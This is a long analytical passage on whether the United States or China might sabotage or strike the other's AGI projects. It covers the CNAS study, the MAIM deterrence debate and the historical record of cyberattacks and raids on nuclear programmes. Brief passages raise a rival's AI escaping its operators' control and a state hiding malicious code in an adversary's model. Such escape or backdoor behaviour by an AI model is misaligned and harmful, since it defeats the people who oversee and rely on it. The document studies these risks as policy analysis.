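The direct cost, C, varies widely with the method. A missile attack uses up scarce weapons, and an attack on chip supplies would hurt the attacker's own industry. In the model's account of a Chinese strike, China still relies on Nvidia chips, so damaging the American supply chain would slow China's own data centres. A cyber operation may cost very little. Mueller observes that when an attack costs little, even a tiny chance of success can make it worth trying, so defences that only lower that chance may not deter it.

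Cheaper attacks, such as cyberattacks, may also carry a lower risk of escalation. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the CNAS study as suggesting that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The study calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous option. These judgements are untested, and past strikes on nuclear programmes provide only indirect evidence. The total risk also grows if the attacker has to strike again each time the victim rebuilds. If each attack has a 2.5 percent chance of causing major escalation, five attacks have a combined chance of about 12 percent.

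The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so E could far exceed anything the attacker hopes to save. This is the strongest reason to doubt that either would bomb the other's leading AI project. It is a weaker reason to doubt that either would try covert sabotage, because a government may convince itself that the other side won't notice or won't respond.

### What do Washington and Beijing believe?

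Mueller argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for deterrence than how close it is. American leaders often talk as if the winner of the AI race will take everything. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and notes that a commission advising Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces much of this language to technology companies, some of which wanted military contracts or looser regulation. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* to tell Trump that America "must win the AI war". Chinese officials can also read these statements, including those made for commercial reasons.

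In January 2025, *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's armed forces, published an article on AGI and war by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University. Hu held the rank of major general and designed the armed forces' first large computer wargaming system. Rong and Hu argued that AGI would favour attackers so strongly that striking first would become the best defence, which would raise the risk of war. They thought better prediction might reduce miscalculation but could also make leaders overconfident. They urged readers to consider how to guard against a surprise attack by an adversary's AGI.

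The article does not show that China's leaders share these fears. Beijing's AI plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through the economy, with adoption targets of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The usual Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so its use in an official document is weak evidence that the government is pursuing AGI. Some Chinese companies are more explicit about that goal. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI developer DeepSeek, has said, "Our destination is AGI." But Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones.

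CNAS concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley's. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans build AGI first, then copy their work and apply it better. Sabotaging American laboratories would then damage the research China hoped to copy. This plan makes sense only while Beijing believes it can catch up, so a sudden American lead could quickly change China's view of preventive attack.

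Beijing may also misjudge who controls American AI. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the Go-playing program AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. A commercial project could therefore look like a military one, even if the US government had little control over it.

### The CNAS study and its headlines

Contingency planning can sound like a threat. The summary of *Superpowers and AGI*, a study Jacob Stokes wrote for CNAS in August 2026, recommends a "scenario exercise" in which officials rehearse when and how they might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. The summary does not recommend a strike, and it also calls for diplomatic channels with China and for preparations to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China builds it first.

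Some coverage presented the exercise as a proposal. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), described the study as "suggesting military strikes". According to TechRadar's headline, a former Obama administration official called for bombing the sites. The *South China Morning Post* headline, as reproduced by the blog *Quick Luddite Notes*, was closer to the study: "US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first".

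Stokes went somewhat further than the summary at an online event where, according to the Hong Kong newspaper, he said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He was still only advising them to prepare, and the study's warning about missiles and bombs suggests he was not enthusiastic about using them. But Chinese planners could reasonably conclude that people close to American policy now discuss attacks on data centres as a real option. If they respond by hiding or protecting their projects, American planners may find those projects more suspicious.

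### Could the leader remove the motive?

Patell and Guest propose a strategy they call restraint, in which the United States would try to convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. In the worked example, if Beijing came to believe that a dominant America was only half as likely to do it serious harm, the expected loss, L, would fall from 100 to 50. A strike would then be worthwhile only if the chance of major escalation were below 1 percent.

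The US government could make such a promise more believable by committing to it publicly, so that breaking it would damage its reputation abroad and draw criticism at home. Patell and Guest also consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern how AI models behave, and changing who may authorise the use of force. A more ambitious approach would make it very difficult or even impossible for the United States to carry out the feared act, but some of the mechanisms they discuss for this depend on technology that does not yet exist.

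Fearon identified the same obstacle in 1995. A penalty that looks severe to a country today may seem trivial once that country is overwhelmingly powerful, so an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it no longer needed to. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. The ordinary threat of a damaged reputation is a weak remedy, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it. Other governments usually punish broken promises by refusing to cooperate later, which matters little to a state that no longer needs their help.

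Intentions can also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Beijing might believe the current president and still worry about the next one, or about how unmatched power would change anyone who held it. Past behaviour offers little guidance, because no American government has ever held that much power.

Patell and Guest concede that restraint would probably fail to reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. They think reassurance is easier in practice, because a real rival would doubt whether such an advantage was possible, whether America would get it and whether America would abuse it. A rival might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case America would have to keep its promise of restraint for only a few years. This is a plausible defence of partial reassurance. In the worked example, a modest fall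 in the expected loss can be enough to make attacking worse than holding back, but it may not be enough if the government already puts the risk of escalation close to zero.

A government may fear that a rival's AI project will escape its operators' control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats this as a separate danger from being overtaken or stumbling into war, and argues that racing makes it worse by encouraging developers to neglect safety. A US promise to use a superintelligent system with restraint would do little to reassure a government that doubts anyone could control one. The paper urges Washington to put safety first, both on its own and together with China, which does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

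## Would a mutual threat of sabotage keep the peace?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, argues that threats to sabotage each other's AI projects could keep the United States and China from racing for dominance. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each side expects the other to sabotage any project that comes close to a monopoly on superintelligence, so neither tries for one.

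The idea of attacking data centres to stop dangerous AI is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international halt to advanced AI development, with participating countries willing to bomb a rogue data centre, as David Abecassis recalls in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*. Yudkowsky wanted governments to agree on the rules first, whereas MAIM in its simplest form needs no agreement.

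### A stand-off that nobody has to design

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the stand-off arises by itself, because a rival's superintelligence endangers other states whether or not the rival can control it, and so gives them a reason to interfere. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME opinion article that makes the case to a wider public, predicts that MAIM will become "the default regime".

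Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that states also have the means to sabotage each other's AI projects. They write that the largest training sites are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Intelligence services and cyber commands need little persuading to prepare, since their job already includes spying on rivals' technology and planning attacks on it.

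The possible attacks form a ladder. The lowest step is espionage, which a government uses to learn how far its rival has got. The next steps are covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres. The highest step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A government would start near the bottom to give its rival a chance to back down before the next step.

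Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect the stand-off to stay safe on its own. They want both sides to discuss the escalation ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want companies to build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and governments to develop better cyber weapons, so that leaders have something to try before missiles. In their view, governments should also learn to tell a dangerous project from a site that only runs chatbots for the public, and eventually inspect each other's sites with the help of AI instead of depending on spies. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid fortifying their projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

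### A threat to act first

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. That condition depended on retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state disables a project before the project can harm it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and call it pre-emption, although an attack on a project still months from success would, strictly speaking, be preventive.

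In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable, and find each one missing or doubtful in the case of AI. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, enough of the victim's weapons will survive to strike back, and those weapons will get through. The weapons also don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all this.

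Hendrycks and Khoja answer that several of these tests apply only to threats of retaliation. A state that sabotages a rival's project does not have to survive an attack first, so it needs no protected reserve of weapons. The victim also does not need to know who was responsible, because the prospect of losing the project is discouraging no matter who causes the loss. They are right about the protected reserve but only partly right about attribution. An anonymous saboteur can ruin a project but cannot bargain with its owner, and the plan relies on bargaining to bring about inspections and restraint.

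The difference from nuclear deterrence also creates a problem for MAIM. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace held because neither superpower could hope to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM requires both to be ready to strike first. A president facing a nuclear attack could at least wait for evidence that missiles were on their way, but one following MAIM would have to order sabotage based on a forecast.

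### What can each side see?

Governments can count chips and photograph data centres, but Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that neither is a reliable guide to progress. Photographs do not reveal better algorithms or more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed far less money and equipment than leading American ones, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

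Arnold also expects progress to come in spurts that intelligence agencies may report too late. At least a dozen American laboratories work on leading models, some at several sites, and Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate. Spying can worsen the rivalry, because a spy sent to learn how far a project has got can also steal its methods. To avoid sabotage, governments may even spread false reports that they are behind.

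Suppose American analysts discover that a Chinese company is collecting advanced chips on an unusual scale. The company may be preparing a nationwide cloud service, which is Arnold's example of an innocent explanation, or it may be preparing to automate its AI research. If Washington sabotages the site and the chips were for a cloud service, it has attacked an ordinary business and given Beijing a reason to retaliate. But if the company automates its research while Washington waits for proof, the threat of sabotage has failed to prevent it.

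Demanding stronger proof reduces false accusations but makes it more likely that a dangerous project will be missed. Suppose there are ten such sites, only one of them dangerous, and analysts recognise the dangerous site 80 percent of the time but wrongly accuse each harmless site 10 percent of the time. On average, they will raise 0.8 correct alarms and 0.9 false ones, so more than half of their alarms will be false. With a stricter standard, they might wrongly accuse each harmless site only 1 percent of the time but recognise the dangerous one only 40 percent of the time. Fewer than a fifth of their alarms would then be false, but they would have a 60 percent chance of missing the dangerous project. These figures are invented, but any government that relied on the threat of sabotage would face the same trade-off.

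Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely. They blame this risk on the race to build superintelligence, in which frightened governments would misread each other's projects with or without MAIM, and they point out that their plan includes inspections to reduce the confusion. This is a good reply to the claim that dropping MAIM would remove the fear, but it does not fully defend the threat. A government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects must use the same poor evidence to decide whether to act, and the threat gives its rival another reason to hide its projects.

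The inspections are also hard to obtain. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents the threat of sabotage as a way to make rivals accept them, but Abecassis, in an essay for MIRI, calls this circular because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity that it needs the inspections to see. He thinks the state would have to threaten other targets, perhaps ones unrelated to AI, and that the rival would regard this as blackmail.

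A government could partly solve this problem by announcing that it will treat a refusal to admit inspectors as grounds for sabotage, since a refusal is easy to see. But it would then be threatening every large data centre whose owner wanted to protect trade secrets, and most of those would be harmless.

### Where is the line?

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human help and design their own successors. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis asks whether a state could reach superintelligence without crossing this line, whether outsiders could tell when a state had crossed it, and whether governments could explain the line clearly to each other.

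He doubts that automated research would work as a red line. AI systems take over research gradually, so there is no clear moment when the line is crossed. A government could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Once AI systems do all the research, there may be very little time left to react.

A line drawn early enough to be safe would catch ordinary commercial products, because a model that is better at programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often find ways to extend a model's abilities after training. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same predictions from outside.

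Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections leave months or years between a recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also argue that a threat need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. Similarly, courts enforce imprecise laws, such as those that require people to behave "reasonably". Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has defined exactly what would make a NATO country shoot one down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would.

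These examples show that a vague threat can still deter. But both sides can see a blackout or an aircraft in foreign airspace, even if they disagree about how serious it is. When a laboratory gives AI a larger share of its research every month, there is no comparable event for both sides to see. Courts decide what was reasonable after hearing both sides, but no court would do that for Washington and Beijing before an attack.

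The nuclear example also weakens the case for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review, which they read as warning that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might draw a nuclear response. If that warning discourages attacks on the power grid, it should also discourage a severe cyberattack on an American AI project. China's threat to sabotage the project would then be less believable.

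If verbal warnings fail, Hendrycks and Khoja expect the rival to learn from the early steps on the escalation ladder that it has crossed a line. But those steps are secret, so engineers who find that a training run has gone wrong may blame their own software. The attacker has to admit to the sabotage for it to work as a warning, which means giving up the secrecy that made the mildest attacks seem safe.

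Abecassis would rather deter advanced AI development altogether, with red lines around the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Foreign governments could see a breach of these lines much sooner. His proposal answers his own objection better than Hendrycks and Khoja do, but he acknowledges that it would delay useful AI along with dangerous AI. States that want the benefits of useful AI would be less willing to accept the red lines.

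### Would sabotage stop a determined rival?

A threat to disable a project is only as strong as the damage that sabotage is expected to do. Owners could rebuild, and Wildeford and Delaney warn that they could also spread training over many sites or put it underground. Abecassis notes that developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice tampering long before the run ends. In two tabletop exercises on AI rivalry, he saw the United States and China sabotage each other repeatedly. Progress slowed, but he had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted it.

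A few games are weak evidence, since their results depend on the designers' and players' assumptions about sabotage. But the results agree with the model of strikes on computing power described earlier, in which the victim usually recovers within a few years.

Sabotage could do harm beyond the lost time. Delaney points out that China might hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. American commanders might then refuse to trust the model with military work, where an advantage would matter most. The United States could check or retrain the model, but might never be sure it had found all the malicious code.

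Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND had a more basic doubt, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that obeys the threat gives up its project, and a state that defies the threat loses the project at worst, so it may as well try. In simplified form, a state keeps racing if

(1 − q) × G − K > R

Here q is the chance that sabotage stops the project, G is the gain from success, K is the cost of trying, and R is what the state gets if it gives up.

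Suppose G is 100 and K is 10, again with invented numbers. If the state gains nothing by giving up, R is zero, and it keeps racing unless sabotage has more than a 90 percent chance of stopping it. Now suppose the other side promises to stop as well, and the resulting safe balance of power is worth 40 to the state, so R is 40. The state then gives up if sabotage has more than a 50 percent chance of succeeding. A moderate threat combined with a believable promise of mutual restraint can therefore do more than a strong threat alone.

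Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if the rival stays in the race. If states tie sabotage to the riskiest methods, above all an intelligence recursion, the rival may choose safer ones. It must also spend money on protection instead of research. This is plausible, but it is a smaller claim than the original one, because the race would still continue, though more slowly and perhaps more safely.

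To make the threat stronger, the attacker would have to add a punishment beyond the loss of the project, such as attacks on targets outside the AI industry. Abecassis warns that this would make the plan much more dangerous. Strategists generally consider preventing an act from succeeding more stable than threatening to punish it, but the limited power of sabotage pushes states towards punishment.

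### First strikes and buried data centres

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warned early on that MAIM could itself cause a crisis. Each government would watch the other's laboratories with "an intensity verging on paranoia", without knowing when the moment of danger had come. Arnold, in his AI Frontiers article, describes how this could lead to an attack. One side fears that its rival will strike because the rival believes that side is close to superintelligence, so it strikes first.

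That reasoning is weaker than its nuclear equivalent. A nuclear first strike might destroy the weapons the victim would use to retaliate, but wrecking a training site leaves the rival's missiles and hackers intact. The attacker's own data centres are therefore no safer, and may well be in more danger.

Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could use it to block an attack. If so, the threat of sabotage gives states another reason to hurry. Companies might shorten safety tests to finish first, and a rival would have to strike earlier, when it knew less. The argument assumes that the new system could quickly provide a nearly complete defence. Mazarr himself has reason to doubt this, since he expects progress to be gradual, but a government could act on the assumption even if it were false.

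Rehman and colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these words better describe a bid for total dominance, and that stopping such a bid is self-defence. Many people would agree if a government really were about to gain unlimited power over others. But the attacker could only guess at the project's purpose, and the company under attack might believe it was building a commercial product. Both governments could therefore claim self-defence and still escalate.

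The dispute over hardening sites against attack raises a similar problem. The obvious response to a threat of sabotage is to guard the data centre, bury it or spread the work among several sites. Each of these weakens the threat, which is why MAIM calls for states to leave their projects somewhat exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a rival fortifies its project anyway, and refuses to negotiate or open it to scrutiny, it will have confirmed its "belligerent intentions".

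This is their weakest reply. Owners have many reasons to protect a data centre, including theft, terrorism and the Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's sites in March 2026. A reinforced roof does not show whether the computers beneath it are training a superintelligence. Their condition that the rival also refuses to negotiate helps a little, but a government may refuse because it resents negotiating under threat. Other states could then treat that refusal as proof of aggression and use it to justify carrying out the threat that caused it.

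Mazarr also makes a practical objection, which is that AI work in each country depends on hundreds of possible targets, and he believes neither country could hit them all without nuclear weapons. That test may be too strict, since sabotaging the leading project might not require hitting every site. But Delaney finds a serious gap in China's escalation ladder, because China apparently cannot fire long-range missiles at the American mainland in a way that would assure Washington they were not carrying nuclear warheads. While the missiles were in flight, a strike on one remote data centre could therefore look like the start of a nuclear war.

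### Where the two sides part

Delaney divides the prediction that MAIM will restrain the United States into three claims and estimates how likely each is, assuming the ones before it are true. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, but notes that the roles could be reversed and that Russia might have even more reason to attack because it has less hope of competing in AI.

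| Claim | Delaney's estimate | An argument for it | An argument against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI automates research | Chinese nuclear weapons would probably still deter an attack |
| China then sabotages American AI and delays it by at least six months | About 60% | A state may take great risks to preserve its sovereignty | China may fear retaliation, or expect to copy or steal the technology |
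| The United States then backs down | About 60% | Avoiding a nuclear war matters more to Americans than dominance | Leaders may think China is bluffing, or fear looking weak |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 percent. They are one researcher's judgement, and the result is sensitive to them. Someone who accepts James Fearon's view that nuclear weapons will keep their value might halve the first estimate, which lowers the result to about 13 percent. Keeping the first estimate and raising the other two to 80 percent gives about 45 percent.

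Hendrycks's critics dispute different parts of his argument. Mazarr mainly disputes the first claim, because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, none of which would give one country complete control. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, likewise cites MAIM as an example of technologists' hype about AI. Wildeford and Delaney also have doubts about the first claim, but they focus on whether China would dare to attack and whether attacks would work. They note that governments now regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the danger, and they point out that mutual assured destruction would also have seemed absurd in 1930.

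Delaney separates whether governments should want MAIM from whether it will happen, because someone could think MAIM unlikely and still hope for it. Whether they should want it depends on how terrible a nuclear war would be, whether slower AI development would help researchers learn to control superintelligence, and how much better or worse it would be for the United States and China to share the future than for the United States to dominate it. A person who thinks uncontrolled AI is almost certain to kill everyone may accept a risk of war that others would find reckless.

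These views lead to opposite advice about data centres. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want remote data centres with less than the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was happening inside and use hackers instead of missiles if they decided to interfere. People who want the United States to race ahead on AI should want fortified sites, training spread over several places, and a firm promise of severe retaliation. Weaker security is a risk whether or not one supports MAIM, because criminals can use the same openings as a foreign government.

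### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr proposes a plan called Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington would also gather better intelligence on AI, keep investing so that it never fell far behind, and prepare its infrastructure and public for attacks by criminals or out-of-control systems. He wants to hide, disperse and defend parts of the AI industry so that no enemy could expect to disable it in a single attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making American AI more resilient, based on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

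The plan suits a gradual transition, in which neither side faces a moment when it must act or lose everything. Mazarr cites reports that Chinese experts do not currently expect such a moment, which fits Beijing's emphasis on spreading AI through the economy. These experts also see long-term advantages in offering open models to the world. Delaney observes that more influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If these accounts are accurate, Beijing has little reason to threaten American laboratories now, and MAIM has not arisen by itself as those who proposed it expected.

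As Mazarr concedes, that could change after a sudden breakthrough. States would then have to keep a promise of restraint despite the fear that had made sabotage attractive. Resilience would help, because a government that doubts an attack would succeed is less likely to order one. But Mazarr also wants each side to be confident that it knows where the other stands. If Beijing hides and disperses its data centres for the same protective reasons as Washington, American analysts will lose some of the information that was meant to reassure them.

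## Do limited attacks stay limited?

A government that sabotages a rival's AI project and hopes to avoid war is relying on the rival to absorb the damage or retaliate in kind. Past cyberattacks and air raids on nuclear sites suggest that such restraint is likely in the first days and weeks but less likely over the following years. Few of the countries attacked in those cases could have retaliated as hard as the United States or China could.

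### How states have answered cyberattacks

Rival states carried out at least 272 cyber operations against each other between 2000 and 2016, according to Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen in the Cato Institute's *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*. Their figures come from a dataset they built with Ryan Maness. The victim replied with a cyber operation of its own within a year in only 89 cases, about a third. Fifty-four of those replies were minor, such as defacing a website. Victims seldom replied with anything more severe than the original attack, and some used sanctions or criminal charges instead.

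Most of these operations were espionage or short disruptions, which are much milder than AI sabotage would be. Only about 15 percent, or 40 cases, aimed to damage or destroy something, and secretly spoiling a training run would belong in that group. The Obama administration also tried to keep the effects of American cyber operations small and nonlethal, so the replies were mild partly because the attacks were. President Trump loosened the rules in 2018, and Valeriano and Jensen warned that this could make escalation more likely.

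In a 2019 survey experiment, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether the weapon used in an attack affects public support for retaliation, separately from the damage it causes. About 1,000 Americans read about an attack on an American power plant. *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider, 2018) sets out nine versions of the story, in which the attacker used hackers, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon and caused economic losses, deaths or radioactive fallout. The researchers then compared support for retaliatory air strikes. People were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for an air strike with similar effects, as Schneider reports in Good Authority's *Are cyber operations a U.S. retaliatory option for the Saudi oil field*. Many would not support even digital retaliation, according to *The Cybersecurity 202* (Marks, 2019).

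A power plant is fairly similar to a data centre, since both are expensive, mostly civilian sites that other services depend on. But a government might believe that losing its leading AI project could let a rival dominate the country, and the respondents were not told that losing the power plant carried that risk.

In war games, American officials have held back even more. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* describes six crisis games that the US Naval War College ran from 2011 to 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. The opposing side launched large cyberattacks, which in at least one game had nuclear effects in allied countries. The American teams knew who was responsible, yet none retaliated for the cyberattacks. In five of the six games, they launched their own cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction.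 They were more willing to put nuclear systems on alert than to launch cyberattacks.

In the remaining game, one person's willingness to take risks broke the pattern. The team's leader wanted to escalate early to dominate, and followed a first wave of cyberattacks with a large conventional offensive. Schneider also suggests that American players could show restraint because their country had stronger conventional and nuclear forces to fall back on. A Chinese government that had just lost its leading AI project might feel less secure.

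### When restraint runs out

The public may show much less restraint when a cyberattack kills people. For *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2021), Shandler, Gross and colleagues showed fictional television reports of terrorist attacks on railways to 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Viewers were less eager for military retaliation after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack if nobody died, but equally eager if the attack killed people. The researchers traced support for retaliation to anger, not to anxiety or a sense of threat. The finding on deadly attacks is hard to reconcile with Kreps and Schneider's result, though people may judge terrorists more harshly than they judge a foreign state.

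Leal and Musgrave's *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (2023) found that Americans generally wanted to answer a cyberattack with another cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory, part II* (2022) reported that pressure for a harsher response rose gradually with the severity of the attack, without a clear cut-off. If that is right, a saboteur who avoids killing anyone reduces the risk of a violent response but cannot rule one out.

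Most of this evidence concerns Americans. In a poll of three countries, Americans preferred proportional responses, while Russians tended to choose either escalation or de-escalation, according to Lawfare's *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence*. A related experiment gave half of its 3,000 American, Russian and Israeli respondents a set of cyber options in a crisis. About half of that group's answers favoured de-escalation and a tenth favoured escalation. In Good Authority's *How cyber operations can help manage crisis escalation with Iran*, Valeriano and Jensen present this as evidence that cyber options help calm a crisis. But respondents without cyber options gave similar answers, so the options may have made little difference.

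There is even less evidence about China. In games described in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), players who made decisions for Beijing preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments. But unlike China's real leaders, these players had no Communist Party colleagues who might accuse them of weakness.

A newer series of games suggests that governments may fail to make threats that would have prevented sabotage. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports on 394 games with 1,090 players. Each player chose an action, then saw any threats from the others and could change the choice before it took effect, so the researchers could see when a threat had prevented an attack, which is normally invisible. Threats stopped planned cyberattacks about as often as they stopped planned conventional attacks, but players made far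 fewer threats when they expected a cyberattack. They seemed to regard such attacks as inevitable. A government that shares this view may never tell its rival which AI projects it would fight over.

### Why victims hold back

In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), Erica Lonergan (then Borghard) and Shawn Lonergan gave four reasons why the victim of a cyberattack may hold back. It may have no suitable cyber weapon ready, since breaking into a particular network takes time. Even a ready weapon has uncertain and often small effects. Using it may also reveal an access route that the victim's spies would rather keep. Finally, most cyberattacks do too little harm to justify a response with bombs. Their later book, *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, adds that secrecy gives leaders time to calm down.

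A state whose AI systems or infrastructure were sabotaged would face the same practical difficulties in retaliating through cyberspace. But it might have suffered far more harm than the usual victim of a cyberattack, especially if its leaders believed they had lost a decisive lead. They might then see conventional weapons as a proportionate response.

The record of cyber operations that did not escalate also comes mostly from periods of relative peace. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that cyber operations relieve pressure in such periods because they give leaders a nonlethal option. In an acute crisis, they argue, cyber operations create more chances for misperception, and attacks and counterattacks can provoke each other until leaders have little choice.

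Leaders have used cyberattacks to avoid something worse even when tension was high. According to CSIS's *How Would Iran Respond to a U.S. Attack?*, Trump cancelled air strikes and approved cyber operations after Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, and later confirmed that he wanted to avoid a larger war. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* disputes the conclusion many analysts draw from such cases, that reversible cyber operations offer a way out of a crisis. Iran had struck first in 2019, so it could treat the hacking of a military network as the end of the exchange, but a state whose main AI project fails without warning has no earlier exchange to treat as finished.

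### What happened after attacks on nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes resemble AI sabotage in motive, because the attackers feared what the programme would produce years later. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) covers cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do so if they had fought the other country before, if its government was highly autocratic and if the two had very different foreign policy interests. American officials could say all of that about China, but the dataset doesn't cover an attack by either country on the other, because both have nuclear weapons.

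On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would supply plutonium for bombs. Iraq did not retaliate. It was already at war with Iran, whose own aircraft had tried to destroy the same reactor the previous autumn. At least in the following months, the raid did not lead to a wider conflict.

Iraq's nuclear programme became secret and grew after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), concluded from Iraqi sources that the programme had lacked direction before the raid, with no firm order to build a weapon. Afterwards Saddam Hussein backed a secret and much better funded effort to enrich uranium. Foreign governments learned its true size only after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors entered the country. During that war, Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's reactor at Dimona.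 Defenders of the raid reply that it removed a possible source of plutonium and that Saddam might have sought the bomb anyway. Even if they are right, Israel could no longer observe Iraq's nuclear programme as it had observed the reactor.

Stuxnet, malicious code that the United States and Israel probably created, made Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges spin at erratic speeds in late 2009 and early 2010. It destroyed up to 10 percent of Iran's enrichment capacity, according to the Cato Institute's *Dealing with Cyberattacks*. Iran could at first mistake the damage for faulty equipment. It did not respond with force. Its engineers replaced the broken centrifuges and kept enriching uranium.

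Over the next few years, Iranian hackers attacked American banks and the computers of Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Sanctions had also given Iran a reason to attack, so these operations were not purely revenge for Stuxnet. The University of Maryland's *Iran, Cyber Retaliation, and a Stress Test for America’s Critical Infrastructure Defense* treats attacks on American financial institutions as part of Iran's lasting habit of responding to outside pressure with cyberattacks. Stuxnet is the closest precedent for secretly sabotaging a training run, and Iran's response fits the general pattern of delay and restraint. But Iran was far weaker than its attackers, and it lost only machines it knew how to replace.

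The attacks on Iran in June 2025 were larger, and so was the immediate response. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites on June 13, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on June 22. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, but it answered the American strikes with a single attack on a US air base in Qatar, after giving notice. The fighting stopped on June 24.

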